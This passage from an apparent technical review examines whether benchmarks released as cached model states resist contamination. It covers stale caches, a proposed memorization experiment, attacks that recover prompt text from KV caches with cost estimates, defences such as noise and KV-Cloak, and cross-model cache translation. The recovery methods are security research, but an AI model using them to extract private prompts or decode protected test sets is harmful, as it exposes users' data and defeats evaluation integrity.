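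Much smaller changes to the weights can also affect how a model uses a fixed cache. *ATTUNER* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that models had trouble choosing which document to read when the documents were cached separately. The researchers left the caches unchanged and trained small additions to the query matrices, amounting to less than 0.05% of the model's parameters. This restored the quality that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had when they read everything as plain text. The training signal came from a copy of the model that could see the full text. A CRD trainer wouldn't have that text but could train on the published answers instead, though they contain less information than the copy's probabilities for every token.

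### Whether stale caches get in the way

A cache is stale if the model's weights have changed since the cache was computed. Training on a CRD changes the weights at every step while the published vectors stay the same, so the model might gradually lose the ability to use them.

After a few training steps, a model can still use its old cache with little change in its predictions. In some reinforcement learning systems, the weights change while the model is still writing a long answer, and recomputing the cache each time would be slow. *PipelineRL* (2025) reports that keeping the old cache shifted the model's output probabilities only slightly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same practice and reports no loss of accuracy. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) tested a cache that was ten updates old, with a prompt of 32,000 tokens. The divergence from predictions made with a fresh cache was about 0.0007, which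 is tiny, though 5.7 times the numerical noise.

Larger updates have less predictable effects. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave new versions of four models their predecessors' caches and had them look up a value in a long list of records.

| Update | 512 tokens, own cache | 512 tokens, old cache | 32K tokens, own cache | 32K tokens, old cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
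| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 98.44% | 99.48% | 86.46% | 90.62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 100.00% | 98.96% | 97.92% | 97.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 95.31% | 98.96% | 25.52% | 31.25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 87.50% | 80.21% | 55.21% | 13.02% |

Most exam questions are shorter than 512 tokens, and at that length the worst drop was about 7 points. But looking up a value is an easy task. When Tao and colleagues tested Flash-0731 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the old cache lowered its score by 3 points on one test and 7 on another.

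*CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that staleness matters. The researchers repeatedly updated a small set of added weights in two Qwen2.5 models and reused caches from earlier versions. Errors generally grew with the number of versions between the cache and the current model, and an old cache could erase most of the model's gains from the updates. Even so, the old cache was good enough to use unchanged in 37 of the 72 conditions tested.

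In all these tests, the model received a stale cache that it had not been trained to read. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ trains the model to read that cache. *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), which describes models that look up keys and values stored during earlier training steps, reports that they seemed to cope with limited staleness by adjusting their queries, though very large memories sometimes made training worse. Woo and colleagues found that an ordinary fine-tuned model did very badly on GSM8K when it had to rely entirely on the original model's cache, while a model trained on such caches kept nearly all its accuracy.

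Staleness is therefore a weak defence for a CRD, because the evaluator loads the same published states that the trainer used. If the target model needs a translation, the trainer can apply it too. An evaluator who derives a new translation from the trained weights would get slightly different vectors, which might reduce the gain.

Staleness could matter more if somebody later tested the model on the plaintext, since the model would then build its own cache with the changed weights. Loos and Eberle (2026) studied a related swap in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had each fine-tuned model answer from the original model's cache. The models mostly kept skills such as extracting records or converting Georgian words to phonetic symbols, but mostly lost habits such as always replying in German. The skills seem to depend mainly on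 the weights the model uses while writing, which can still be trained with a CRD. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 12 tasks did not include memorized test answers and the models had trained on their own caches.

### What "unlearnable" should mean

Al-Lawati and colleagues define unlearnability by the model's "generalized performance", but they limit the requirement to current standard training methods. This makes the claim mostly about today's software, and it would stop being true once fixed-cache training became common. If the requirement covered all training methods, the GSM8K result would count against the claim, since training on fixed caches improved the model's performance on questions outside the training set.

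The criterion should also be the score on the released test, rather than general performance. Under the definition as written, even the plaintext test sets that Sun and colleagues used to imitate cheating would have counted as unlearnable, because the models' general abilities did not improve.

One way to do this, which is not in the position paper, is to divide new questions at random into a released set $R$ and a held-out set $H$. Let $\Delta A_R$ and $\Delta A_H$ be the changes in accuracy on the two sets after training on the encoded version of $R$. The file resists contamination if $\Delta A_R$ is close to zero. If it isn't, the difference

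$$\Delta A_R - \Delta A_H$$

estimates how much of the gain comes from memorizing particular items. If accuracy rose by 20 points on the released questions and by 5 on the others, about 15 points would be memorization. The other 5 would come from something more general, such as familiarity with the format or real skill. Both parts make the model's score hard to compare with those of models that never trained on the file.

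### An experiment that would settle the question

Woo and colleagues tested their models on questions that were not in the training data, so their results don't show how well a model can memorize individual test items from fixed caches. A fairly small experiment could measure this. It might use Llama-3.1-8B as both anchor and target, which avoids translation error, and 1,000 MMLU questions, half of them released and half held out.

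The experimenter would replace every reference answer with a random letter. The model has probably seen MMLU before, but neither that nor knowledge of the subject would help it guess these letters. Before training, it should match about 25% of them. With 500 questions, chance would move this figure by roughly 4 points in either direction, so a score well above 30% after training would have to come from memorization.

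Four copies of the model would then train on the released half:

- One predicts the letter directly from the released hidden state, so only the last layer and output head can change.
- One predicts it after the appended tokens "Answer:", so every layer can change.
- One trains on the plaintext questions, with the loss on the letter alone. This shows how much a model can memorize without any protection.
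- The control trains like the "Answer:" copy, but with the letters shuffled among the questions. It should stay near 25% on the original key. If it doesn't, something other than memorization is raising the scores.

Woo and colleagues' settings would be a reasonable start: the AdamW optimizer, 16 examples per update and learning rates between 0.000002 and 0.0001. They made one pass through their data, while Sun and colleagues made three passes through the test to imitate cheating. A determined developer might make ten, so the experiment should cover one to ten passes. The 500 caches would take up about 5 GB uncompressed, at 75 tokens per question.

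The main measure is how often each copy's answers match the random key when it is given the released caches. If the "Answer:" copy matches the key nearly as often as the plaintext copy, a CRD does not resist deliberate training. If it stays near 25% at every learning rate and number of passes, Al-Lawati and colleagues' claim holds beyond standard training code. Each copy should also answer the released questions in plaintext, once in the original prompt format and once reworded. A model that matched the key only on the caches would have linked the letters to the published vectors rather than to the questions, but its public score would be just as misleading.

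A test with random letters can show that memorization is possible, but not how much a real score would rise. To measure that, the experimenter would need about 1,000 newly written problems with their true answers, split in the same way, and could then compare $\Delta A_R$ with $\Delta A_H$. Repeating the test with a target from another model family would show whether the gain remains after translation.

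## Recovering the question text from cached states

The released vectors don't contain a question's words, but the curator computed them from those words with a model that anyone may be able to download. Al-Lawati and colleagues require that recovering the plaintext be impractical. They acknowledge that attackers have recovered text from caches, but argue that this should matter less for a CRD because internal states lose detail and because one known attack is much less effective on models with grouped-query attention, which many current models use. However, the study they cite about that attack includes another that works almost perfectly on grouped-query models, and a 2025 theorem contradicts the claim about lost detail.

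### Three recovery methods

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied companies that run language models and store their users' caches unencrypted. The attacker in their study has the cache and the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads a CRD made with an open anchor model.

Algebraic inversion reverses the multiplication that produced a key. Since $k_t = h_t W_K$, an attacker who knows $W_K$ can compute

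$$h_t = k_t W_K^{-1}$$

Many models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, but the attacker knows the position and can undo the rotation. In the first layer, inverting $W_K$ then identifies the token's starting vector, which the attacker can look up in the model's embedding table. In deeper layers, it gives a hidden state that mixes in earlier tokens, and no table lists those states. The method also needs $W_K$ to be square and invertible. That holds in older models with multi-head attention, where every query head has its own keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention (GQA), $W_K$ turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so many different vectors give the same key.

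Matching, which Luo and colleagues call a collision attack, avoids inversion. The attacker guesses a token, runs it through a local copy of the model, and compares the resulting key with the stored one. The best guess $\hat{x}_t$ is the token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ whose key is closest:

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left\lVert k_t - k_t(v \mid \hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{t-1}) \right\rVert$$

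The attacker then adds this token to the recovered text and moves on to the next position. The attacker needs the cached states from only one layer, and any layer works.

In the third method, the attacker loads the whole cache, appends "Repeat the previous content." and lets the model generate a response. This method takes a single pass and no search.

Matching is easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose that a model knows only five tokens and an attacker has the second-layer keys for "Capital of Peru". The attacker tries all five tokens at each position and gets these distances, which are made up for illustration:

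| Candidate | Position 1 | Position 2, after *Capital* | Position 3, after *Capital of* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capital* | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| *Price* | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| *of* | 8.8 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| *Peru* | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| *Chile* | 7.5 | 8.4 | 3.1 |

The attacker needs 15 comparisons, although there are 125 possible three-token texts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the attacker would need at most 384,000 comparisons for about $2 \times 10^{15}$ texts. The search stays small because no position depends on a later one, so the attacker can identify the tokens one at a time. This also means that a mistake affects the positions after it. If the attacker had chosen *in* at position 2, they would have computed every candidate key at position 3 from the wrong context.

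Luo and colleagues speed up the search by trying likely tokens first, in batches of 256. The search stops when one candidate's distance is more than three standard deviations below the average of its batch. About 0.13% of wrong tokens fall below that threshold by chance, so if the right token is 64th in the queue, the search finds it only 91.84% of the time. These errors add up over a whole prompt. An attacker can set a better threshold by first running known text through the model and measuring the distances for right and wrong tokens. Luo and colleagues treat these measurements as extra knowledge that an attacker may or may not have, but anyone can make them when the anchor is open.

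### Results on seven models

Luo and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the recovered text with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated text scores below about 0.1. In the table, inversion and matching use only the first layer's cache, while the repeat request uses the caches of all layers.

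| Model that made the cache | Attacker's weights | Inversion | Matching | Matching, measured threshold | Repeat request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (multi-head) | Same | 1.000 | 0.449 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (GQA) | Same | 1.000 | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.544 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (GQA) | Same | 0.055 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (GQA) | Same | 0.071 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
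| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (GQA) | Same | 0.229 | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (GQA) | Llama-3.1-8B, its base model | 0.083 | 0.642 | 0.894 | 0.610 |
| Llama-2-7B (multi-head) | LLaMA-7B | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.087 |

The inversion column supports what Al-Lawati and colleagues say about GQA, except for Llama-3.2-1B, where inversion recovered the text. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a key matrix of high rank relative to the size of the hidden state. That explanation is doubtful because the ratio is one quarter in this model, but inversion failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where it is also one quarter, and on Llama-3.2-3B, where it is one third.

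For a CRD, the column for matching with a measured threshold matters more. It shows complete recovery from every GQA model whose weights the attacker had. The middle and last layers scored at least 0.983, so leaving the first layer out of the file would not help, even if the target model could do without it. The attack also works on benchmark text, with a score of 1.000 for all three layers on GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B.

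Matching fails when the attacker has only an unrelated model's weights, as in the last row. This does not protect a CRD with an open anchor, because evaluators have to know which model the curator used. Secretly fine-tuning the anchor would not hide much either. Luo and colleagues recovered most of the text from the distilled DeepSeek model's first layer using only the public base model.

### How long it would take to decode a benchmark

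Whether recovery is practical also depends on its cost. Luo and colleagues report an average of 2.17 seconds to recover a prompt from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B when they searched only the likeliest eighth of the vocabulary. For the 14,042 questions in MMLU, that gives

$$14{,}042 \times 2.17 \text{ s} \approx 30{,}500 \text{ s} \approx 8.5 \text{ hours}$$

This assumes that the questions are about as long as the chat prompts, that the anchor is equally small, and that the attacker has similar hardware. The figure is for basic matching, which makes some mistakes. The restricted search kept 96.1% of the accuracy of searching the whole vocabulary. The full search took 5.06 seconds per prompt, so it would take just under 20 hours for MMLU. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the restricted search would take about three days with an 8-billion-parameter anchor. Renting a graphics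 processor for that long, at a few dollars an hour, would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

The attention equations suggest a much quicker method, which Luo and colleagues did not test. In most current models, a first-layer value vector depends only on its own token, because these models apply the rotation for position only to queries and keys. An attacker could compute the value vector of every token in the vocabulary once, then look up each cached vector in that list. With Llama-3.1-8B and 75 tokens per question, decoding MMLU would take about a million lookups among 128,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. That is roughly $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in minutes at most. GQA shortens the vectors, but they are still easily long enough to tell tokens apart.

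Deliberate recovery also weakens the protection against accidental training on the test. Crawlers will not decode a cache, but if one person decodes it and posts the questions, crawlers will collect them like any other text.

### Whether internal states lose detail

Al-Lawati and colleagues' other argument is about information: if many texts lead to nearly the same state, an attacker can't tell which of them the curator used. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same state. Let $r(s; \theta_T)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta_T$ after $T$ training steps. With probability one over the random starting weights,

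$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective.

The theorem applies to Transformers with a finite vocabulary and maximum length, in which each position uses only itself and earlier positions. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with kinks. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, computed on all the data or on small batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

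To prove that different prompts almost always produce different final states, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They construct one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Randomly chosen weights therefore have no chance of making the distance zero. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the same is true after training.

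Somebody can still build a model that violates the theorem's conclusion, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart two states are, which matters for a file that stores each number in 16 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions, which they define as two states less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, compared about 5 billion pairs in each model, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They found no collisions among these pairs either, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

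The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt using the same token-by-token search as matching, but it works on hidden states instead of keys and uses gradients to choose which candidates to try. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, it needs at most $T \times |\mathcal{V}|$ attempts, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size.

| Model | Prompts | Tokens recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 s |
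| GPT-2 Small, candidates in random order | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 3,890 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 s |

At 55 seconds per token, SipIt would take almost two years to decode MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B on one processor. The method of Luo and colleagues is far faster, so the SipIt result is stronger evidence that the information is present than that SipIt should be used to extract it.

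Similar texts can still have similar states, but an attacker who recovers a question token by token doesn't have to distinguish it from all its paraphrases. At each step, the attacker only has to distinguish between texts that share all the earlier tokens and differ in the next one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the whole text if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two such texts.

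By the theorem, the last token's final state alone identifies the whole prompt, but nobody has found an efficient way to read the text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave that to future work, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of gradient-based recovery, also starts from the states at every position. A curator can't make recovery harder by storing only the final state, because the target model would then have nothing to attend to.

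### Adding noise or dropping entries

Adding random noise to the released vectors is one of the defences that Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest. Differential privacy is a standard way to decide how much noise to add. A randomized procedure $F$ satisfies it if, for any two similar inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P[F(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[F(x') \in S] + \delta$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the noisy file would look much the same whichever question it came from. Values around 1 to 10 are typical. Luo and colleagues found that noise at those levels destroyed the model's accuracy, so they also tried values in the millions and above, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. They used $\delta = 10^{-5}$ throughout. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B, with basic matching on the last layer. SQuAD is a reading comprehension test.

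| Noise setting | MMLU accuracy | SQuAD score | Text recovered by matching (BERTScore) | Text recovered by repeat request (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 33.5% | 45.7% | 0.894 | 0.544 |
| $\varepsilon = 10^9$ | 29.9% | 44.3% | 0.886 | 0.524 |
| $\varepsilon = 10^8$ | 26.2% | 25.8% | 0.849 | 0.393 |
| $\varepsilon = 10^7$ | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.672 | 0.131 |

The benchmark becomes unusable long before its text is safe, and Llama-3.1-8B shows this even more clearly. At $\varepsilon = 10^8$, its MMLU accuracy fell from 66.8% to 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its SQuAD score fell from 70.8% to 2.6%. Matching with a measured threshold still scored 0.999 at recovering text from the last layer.

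Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found the same pattern with hidden states from the middle of Llama-3-8B. Adding enough noise to the starting vectors to push MMLU accuracy below 40% barely affected recovery. Stronger noise stopped recovery but also reduced accuracy to chance. Randomly zeroing 70% or more of the hidden state's entries also reduced the model to guessing, but the recovered text stayed fairly close in meaning to the original. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits hardly affected the model or the attack.

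Noise degrades the model's performance more than the attacker's because the attacker's task is easier. The attacker only has to find which of a limited number of tokens best fits a vector of a thousand or more numbers, and errors in individual numbers tend to cancel out. The attacker can also choose the layer where this works best. The model has to use every noisy vector in every layer, and errors in the early layers affect all the later ones.

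Dropping cache entries prevents an attacker from matching the missing vectors, but the remaining entries may still reveal the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues list compression among the defences but also write that recovery attacks remain effective on compressed caches. Luo and colleagues argue that the repeat request should still work after eviction because the remaining entries preserve the gist, but they give no measurements. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing parts of caches, provides some evidence that a token leaves traces in the entries that follow it. In its test, a prompt contained a family name just before a passage, and only the passage's cache was kept. The model sometimes produced the name when given that cache. Dropping many entries would also lower scores on short exam questions.

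### Withholding the anchor's weights

Keeping the anchor's weights private, as Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest for sensitive data, would stop an attacker from running candidate tokens through a local copy. But if the owner's encoding service is open to the public, the attacker can submit candidate texts to it and compare the resulting caches with the released ones.

Recovering question text from first-layer values takes little compute because each token always has the same value vector in that layer. An attacker could submit a few texts that together contain every token in the vocabulary, and the returned caches would form a complete dictionary for every benchmark encoded with that anchor. This would require encoding about 128,000 tokens. Restricting the service to approved curators would prevent this attack.

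Even then, the first-layer values would be a substitution cipher, with a fixed symbol for each token. An MMLU-sized release would contain about a million of these symbols. The most frequent ones would stand for commas, line breaks and words like "the", and an attacker could work out many others from their neighbours. If the release also included caches for the sample questions in the datacard, these would reveal what some of the symbols stand for. This too follows from the attention equations and not from an experiment, but for centuries cryptographers have broken such ciphers by counting symbols. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, list token frequencies among the clues that a protection method has to withstand.

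Dong and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover text from hidden states without the model's weights. They submitted texts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, collected the hidden states from its middle layer, and trained a small translation model, T5, to turn the states back into text. On short instructions similar to its training data, averaging 26 tokens, the translator reproduced 61% of the prompts exactly. On a different set, averaging 89 tokens, it reproduced 13%. When trained on general prompts, it did badly on long programming problems. An unusual benchmark would therefore be harder to recover, unless the attacker could get the owner to encode similar questions. Dong and colleagues expect their methods to work on caches too, but tested them only on hidden states.

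### Scrambling the cache with secret keys

KV-Cloak, the defence that Luo and colleagues propose, changes the vectors in a way that the holder of a secret can undo exactly. It takes the cache in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. If $K$ is the matrix of one block's keys, the stored version is

$$K' = S \hat{P} (K + A) M$$

$A$ is a secret mask with some very large entries, $\hat{P}$ shuffles the tokens into a new random order for every block, and $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. Anyone who knows $S$, $M$ and $A$ can reverse the mixing, use the large entries to work out where the shuffle put each row of the mask, and subtract the mask. The keys are still shuffled, but this doesn't affect the model's output, because each key already encodes its position and the values have moved with their keys.

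In Luo and colleagues' tests, this scrambling lowered the scores of all three attacks to at most 0.113, the level of unrelated text. MMLU accuracy was unchanged in all six models because the scrambling, unlike noise, can be reversed exactly.

KV-Cloak suits a company that creates, stores and reuses its own cache, because the secret matrices that scramble it (only 898 kilobytes for Llama-3.1-8B) never have to leave the company's machines. With a public benchmark, everyone who runs the test needs the matrices to unscramble the cache, and anyone who has them can use the attacks that KV-Cloak was meant to stop.

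The curator could try to hide $M$ by building it into a modified copy of the anchor. Luo and colleagues already do this to save time, multiplying the secret matrices into the model's weights in advance. But if the anchor is open, an attacker could compare the modified weights with the public ones and solve for $M$.

The scheme protects text poorly even when its matrices stay secret. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack that estimates how to reverse the mixing. In tests with 3,000 real chat prompts on eleven models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the attack first recovered every token but not the order. A search for the most likely order then produced text with an average similarity of 0.947 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper proposes a replacement, VeilKV, which is also designed for authorized reuse of a cache, so an evaluator would still need authorization.

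### Whether a model can answer from a state it can't repeat

A developer can prompt a model to repeat the question, since a model that can use the cache to calculate a train's arrival time can also use it to output the departure time. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the repeat request recovered much less than matching did, with an average score of 0.58. But they did not train the models for this task, and some had not been tuned to follow instructions. A developer could encode millions of ordinary texts with the anchor and train a model to reproduce each one from its cache. Woo and colleagues have already trained models to produce long answers from fixed caches, and here the answer would be the original text.

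Even an encoding that kept only what the answer depends on would reveal much of the question. Dropping the names and story from an arithmetic problem would hide the exact wording, but a model could still write a new problem with the same numbers and solution. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded murder mysteries raised scores on related ones, so a paraphrase can be enough for contamination. The curator also has a reason to keep more details, because they can't tell in advance which ones a future model will use.

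There is a formal result of this kind for a related setting. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, consider users who randomize their prompts before sending them to a model they can't inspect. If $\epsilon_p$ measures how much of the prompt leaks and $\epsilon_u$ how much usefulness the user loses, then under the theorem's assumptions

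$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}\,\epsilon_p + \epsilon_u \;\ge\; C_2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P \,\|\, \breve{P})$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants, and the last factor measures how much real prompts differ statistically from unrelated ones. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the protection method, so leakage and loss can't both be close to zero. The theorem doesn't cover caches, and it assumes that the model stays the same.

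Lin and colleagues avoid that assumption by scrambling the prompt and the model's weights together. In their system, AloePri, a client secretly renumbers the vocabulary, changes the model to match, and gives the changed model to a server. The server works on scrambled text and returns scrambled answers, which only the client can decode. With the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, accuracy fell by at most 3.5% and the attacks recovered less than 5% of the tokens. Several earlier methods that Lin and colleagues tested reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still leaked over half of the tokens.

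AloePri works because the party that runs the model never learns the secret. To use it for a benchmark, the curator would have to receive each developer's weights, prepare a scrambled copy and decode the answers. The developer could run the test but not score it, and the curator would become the trusted examiner that a CRD was supposed to make unnecessary. Evaluators who run a test on their own machines and read the results need everything required to make the model answer, and nothing in the file can stop them from prompting the model for the question instead. Only control over the computation could prevent this, for example through secure hardware that runs the test but blocks other requests.

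## Translating cached states between models with ordinary attention

So far, the model answering the questions has mostly been the anchor that encoded them. A public benchmark has to work for other models too, which means translating the anchor's keys and values. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose two ways to do this but tested neither on a cache. In the near term, an evaluator would compute a linear map from the weights of the anchor and the target. In the long term, every model's states would be represented by comparisons with the same few hundred samples. Several other groups built cache translators in 2026, mainly to save computation when a conversation moves from one model to another. Their results are the best available evidence of how well a CRD would work on other models.

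### Maps computed from weights alone

The near-term route adapts a method for reusing fine-tuning. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, moved LoRA adapters between models. An adapter is a compact set of changes, $\Delta W_s$, that fine-tuning adds to a weight matrix $W_s$ of the source model. The method first applies a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of output and input directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches them. It keeps the $r$ strongest pairs from the source matrix and from the matching target matrix $W_t$:

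$$W_s \approx U_s \Sigma_s V_s^\top, \qquad W_t \approx U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top$$

It then looks for linear maps that carry the source's directions onto the target's:

$$\hat P_U = \arg\min_P \lVert P U_s - U_t \rVert_F^2, \qquad \hat P_V = \arg\min_P \lVert P V_s - V_t \rVert_F^2$$

With the aligned directions $\tilde U_s = \hat P_U U_s$ and $\tilde V_s = \hat P_V V_s$, the method condenses the adapter into a small matrix $C$ and then expands it into the translated adapter $\Delta W_t$:

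$$C = \tilde U_s^\top \Delta W_s \tilde V_s, \qquad \Delta W_t = \tilde U_s\, C\, \tilde V_s^\top$$

Al-Lawati and colleagues like this calculation because it uses no text. But the alignment step always succeeds, whatever the two models have learned. The columns of $U_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $P = U_t U_s^\top$ gives $P U_s = U_t$ exactly, as it would for two matrices of random numbers. The map sends the source's strongest direction to the target's strongest, the second to the second, and so on, but matched directions may not carry the same information in the two models. The decomposition also doesn't fix the sign of each direction, so a translated entry could come out positive or negative depending on a convention in the software. Finally, the formula for $C$ multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes whenever the source and target differ in width.

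Xia and colleagues tested the method on four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice tests. They report that transferred adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.848% over the model without an adapter. But the 16 gains in their main table average about 0.67%, and four of them are zero. Adapters trained directly on the target model gained roughly twice as much on average.

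A failed translation also does little harm with adapters, because the target still has its own weights and answers about as well as before. The method skips any matrix that has no counterpart of the same name in the target. In contrast, a target model that receives a CRD relies entirely on the translated cache, and it needs one in every layer. Al-Lawati and colleagues say that the same machinery "motivates" their extension to keys and values, but they do not spell it out.

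### Similarities to shared samples

The long-term route avoids matching directions. Every model processes the same public samples, $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and describes a state $x$ by its similarity to each of them:

$$r(x) = \left[\, \mathrm{sim}(x, a_1),\; \dots,\; \mathrm{sim}(x, a_k) \,\right]^\top$$

Suppose one model represents a question as $(3, 4)$ and two samples as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The cosines between the question and the samples are 0.6 and 0.8. A second model, whose space is the first rotated by 90 degrees, represents the question as $(-4, 3)$ and the samples as $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. All the coordinates differ, but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, which describe an input by these cosines, in 2023 and tested them on image networks, graph networks and text encoders. Moschella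 and colleagues connected the encoder of one model to the decoder of another without further training, typically with 100 to 500 samples.

A finished language model's attention uses the model's own keys and values, though, not a list of similarities. An evaluator would have to find the target vector that has the right similarity to each of the target model's own sample vectors. For one attention head with 128-number keys, this takes at least 128 independent samples. Llama-3.1-8B stores 1,024 numbers as keys in each layer, so 500 samples would be too few unless the evaluator handled each head separately. Cosines also discard length. The vector $(6, 8)$ has the same similarities as $(3, 4)$, but as a key it would produce attention scores twice as large.

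In 2023, Maiorca and colleagues used paired samples to estimate a direct map from one space to the other. The simplest of the 2026 translators do something similar with many more samples.

### The case for a shared geometry

Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that translation should work because well-trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways. They rely partly on model stitching, in which researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable linear layer. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that they could often join networks with different architectures and training methods with little drop in performance. Al-Lawati and colleagues also cite the more ambitious Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as models grow and handle more kinds of tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical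 model of reality. If so, translation should get easier as models improve.

Neither finding is enough for a CRD. Bansal and colleagues trained their connecting layer on data, so stitching shows that a good map exists, but not that it can be computed from the weights. A stitched network also passes on its state at only one depth, and the upper network computes everything after that, whereas a cache translator has to supply usable keys and values at every depth. Even with convergence, two models can represent most of the world alike and still differ in the details that determine whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is 48 or 84.

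The 2026 measurements raise a harder problem for the optimistic view that broad similarity is enough for translation. Translation did not work reliably even between two sizes of the same model, and a closer match between their states did not mean better answers.

### NVIDIA's linear map

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built the simplest translator that has worked on real caches. The group, at the chip company NVIDIA, gave both models the same 500 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Each passage was 1,024 tokens long. Taking every fourth token gave about 128,000 pairs of source and target vectors for each attention head. A ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, then finds the matrix that best predicts the target's vectors from the source's:

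$$W^* = \left( X^\top X + \lambda I \right)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the source model's keys for one token, the same row of $Y$ holds the target head's key, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Heo and colleagues fit values in the same way, with a separate matrix. The fit has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient training. It took 47 to 87 minutes per pair of models on a machine with eight H100 processors.

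The source and target usually have different numbers of layers, so Heo and colleagues had to choose which source layers to use for each target layer. They scored every source layer by how much of the variance in the target's keys and values it could explain by itself, then joined the vectors from the best $k$ layers into one input. From Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, the best single layer explained 56% of the variance in keys and 32% in values, on average. Using eight layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%. With eight layers of eight heads each, the map uses 8,192 numbers to predict a 128-number key. Heo and colleagues chose $k$ for each pair of models by trying different numbers of layers on the benchmarks themselves.

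Keys need one more step because of the rotation that encodes their position. The translator removes the source's rotation, applies the map, and adds the target's rotation:

$$\hat K_t = \left( K_s\, R_s^{-1}\, W_K + b_K \right) R_t$$

The map then doesn't depend on position and should carry over to prompts longer than the 1,024-token passages. On short prompts, leaving the rotation in made almost no difference. But removing it without putting it back reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 78.1% to 25.8%, about the same as guessing.

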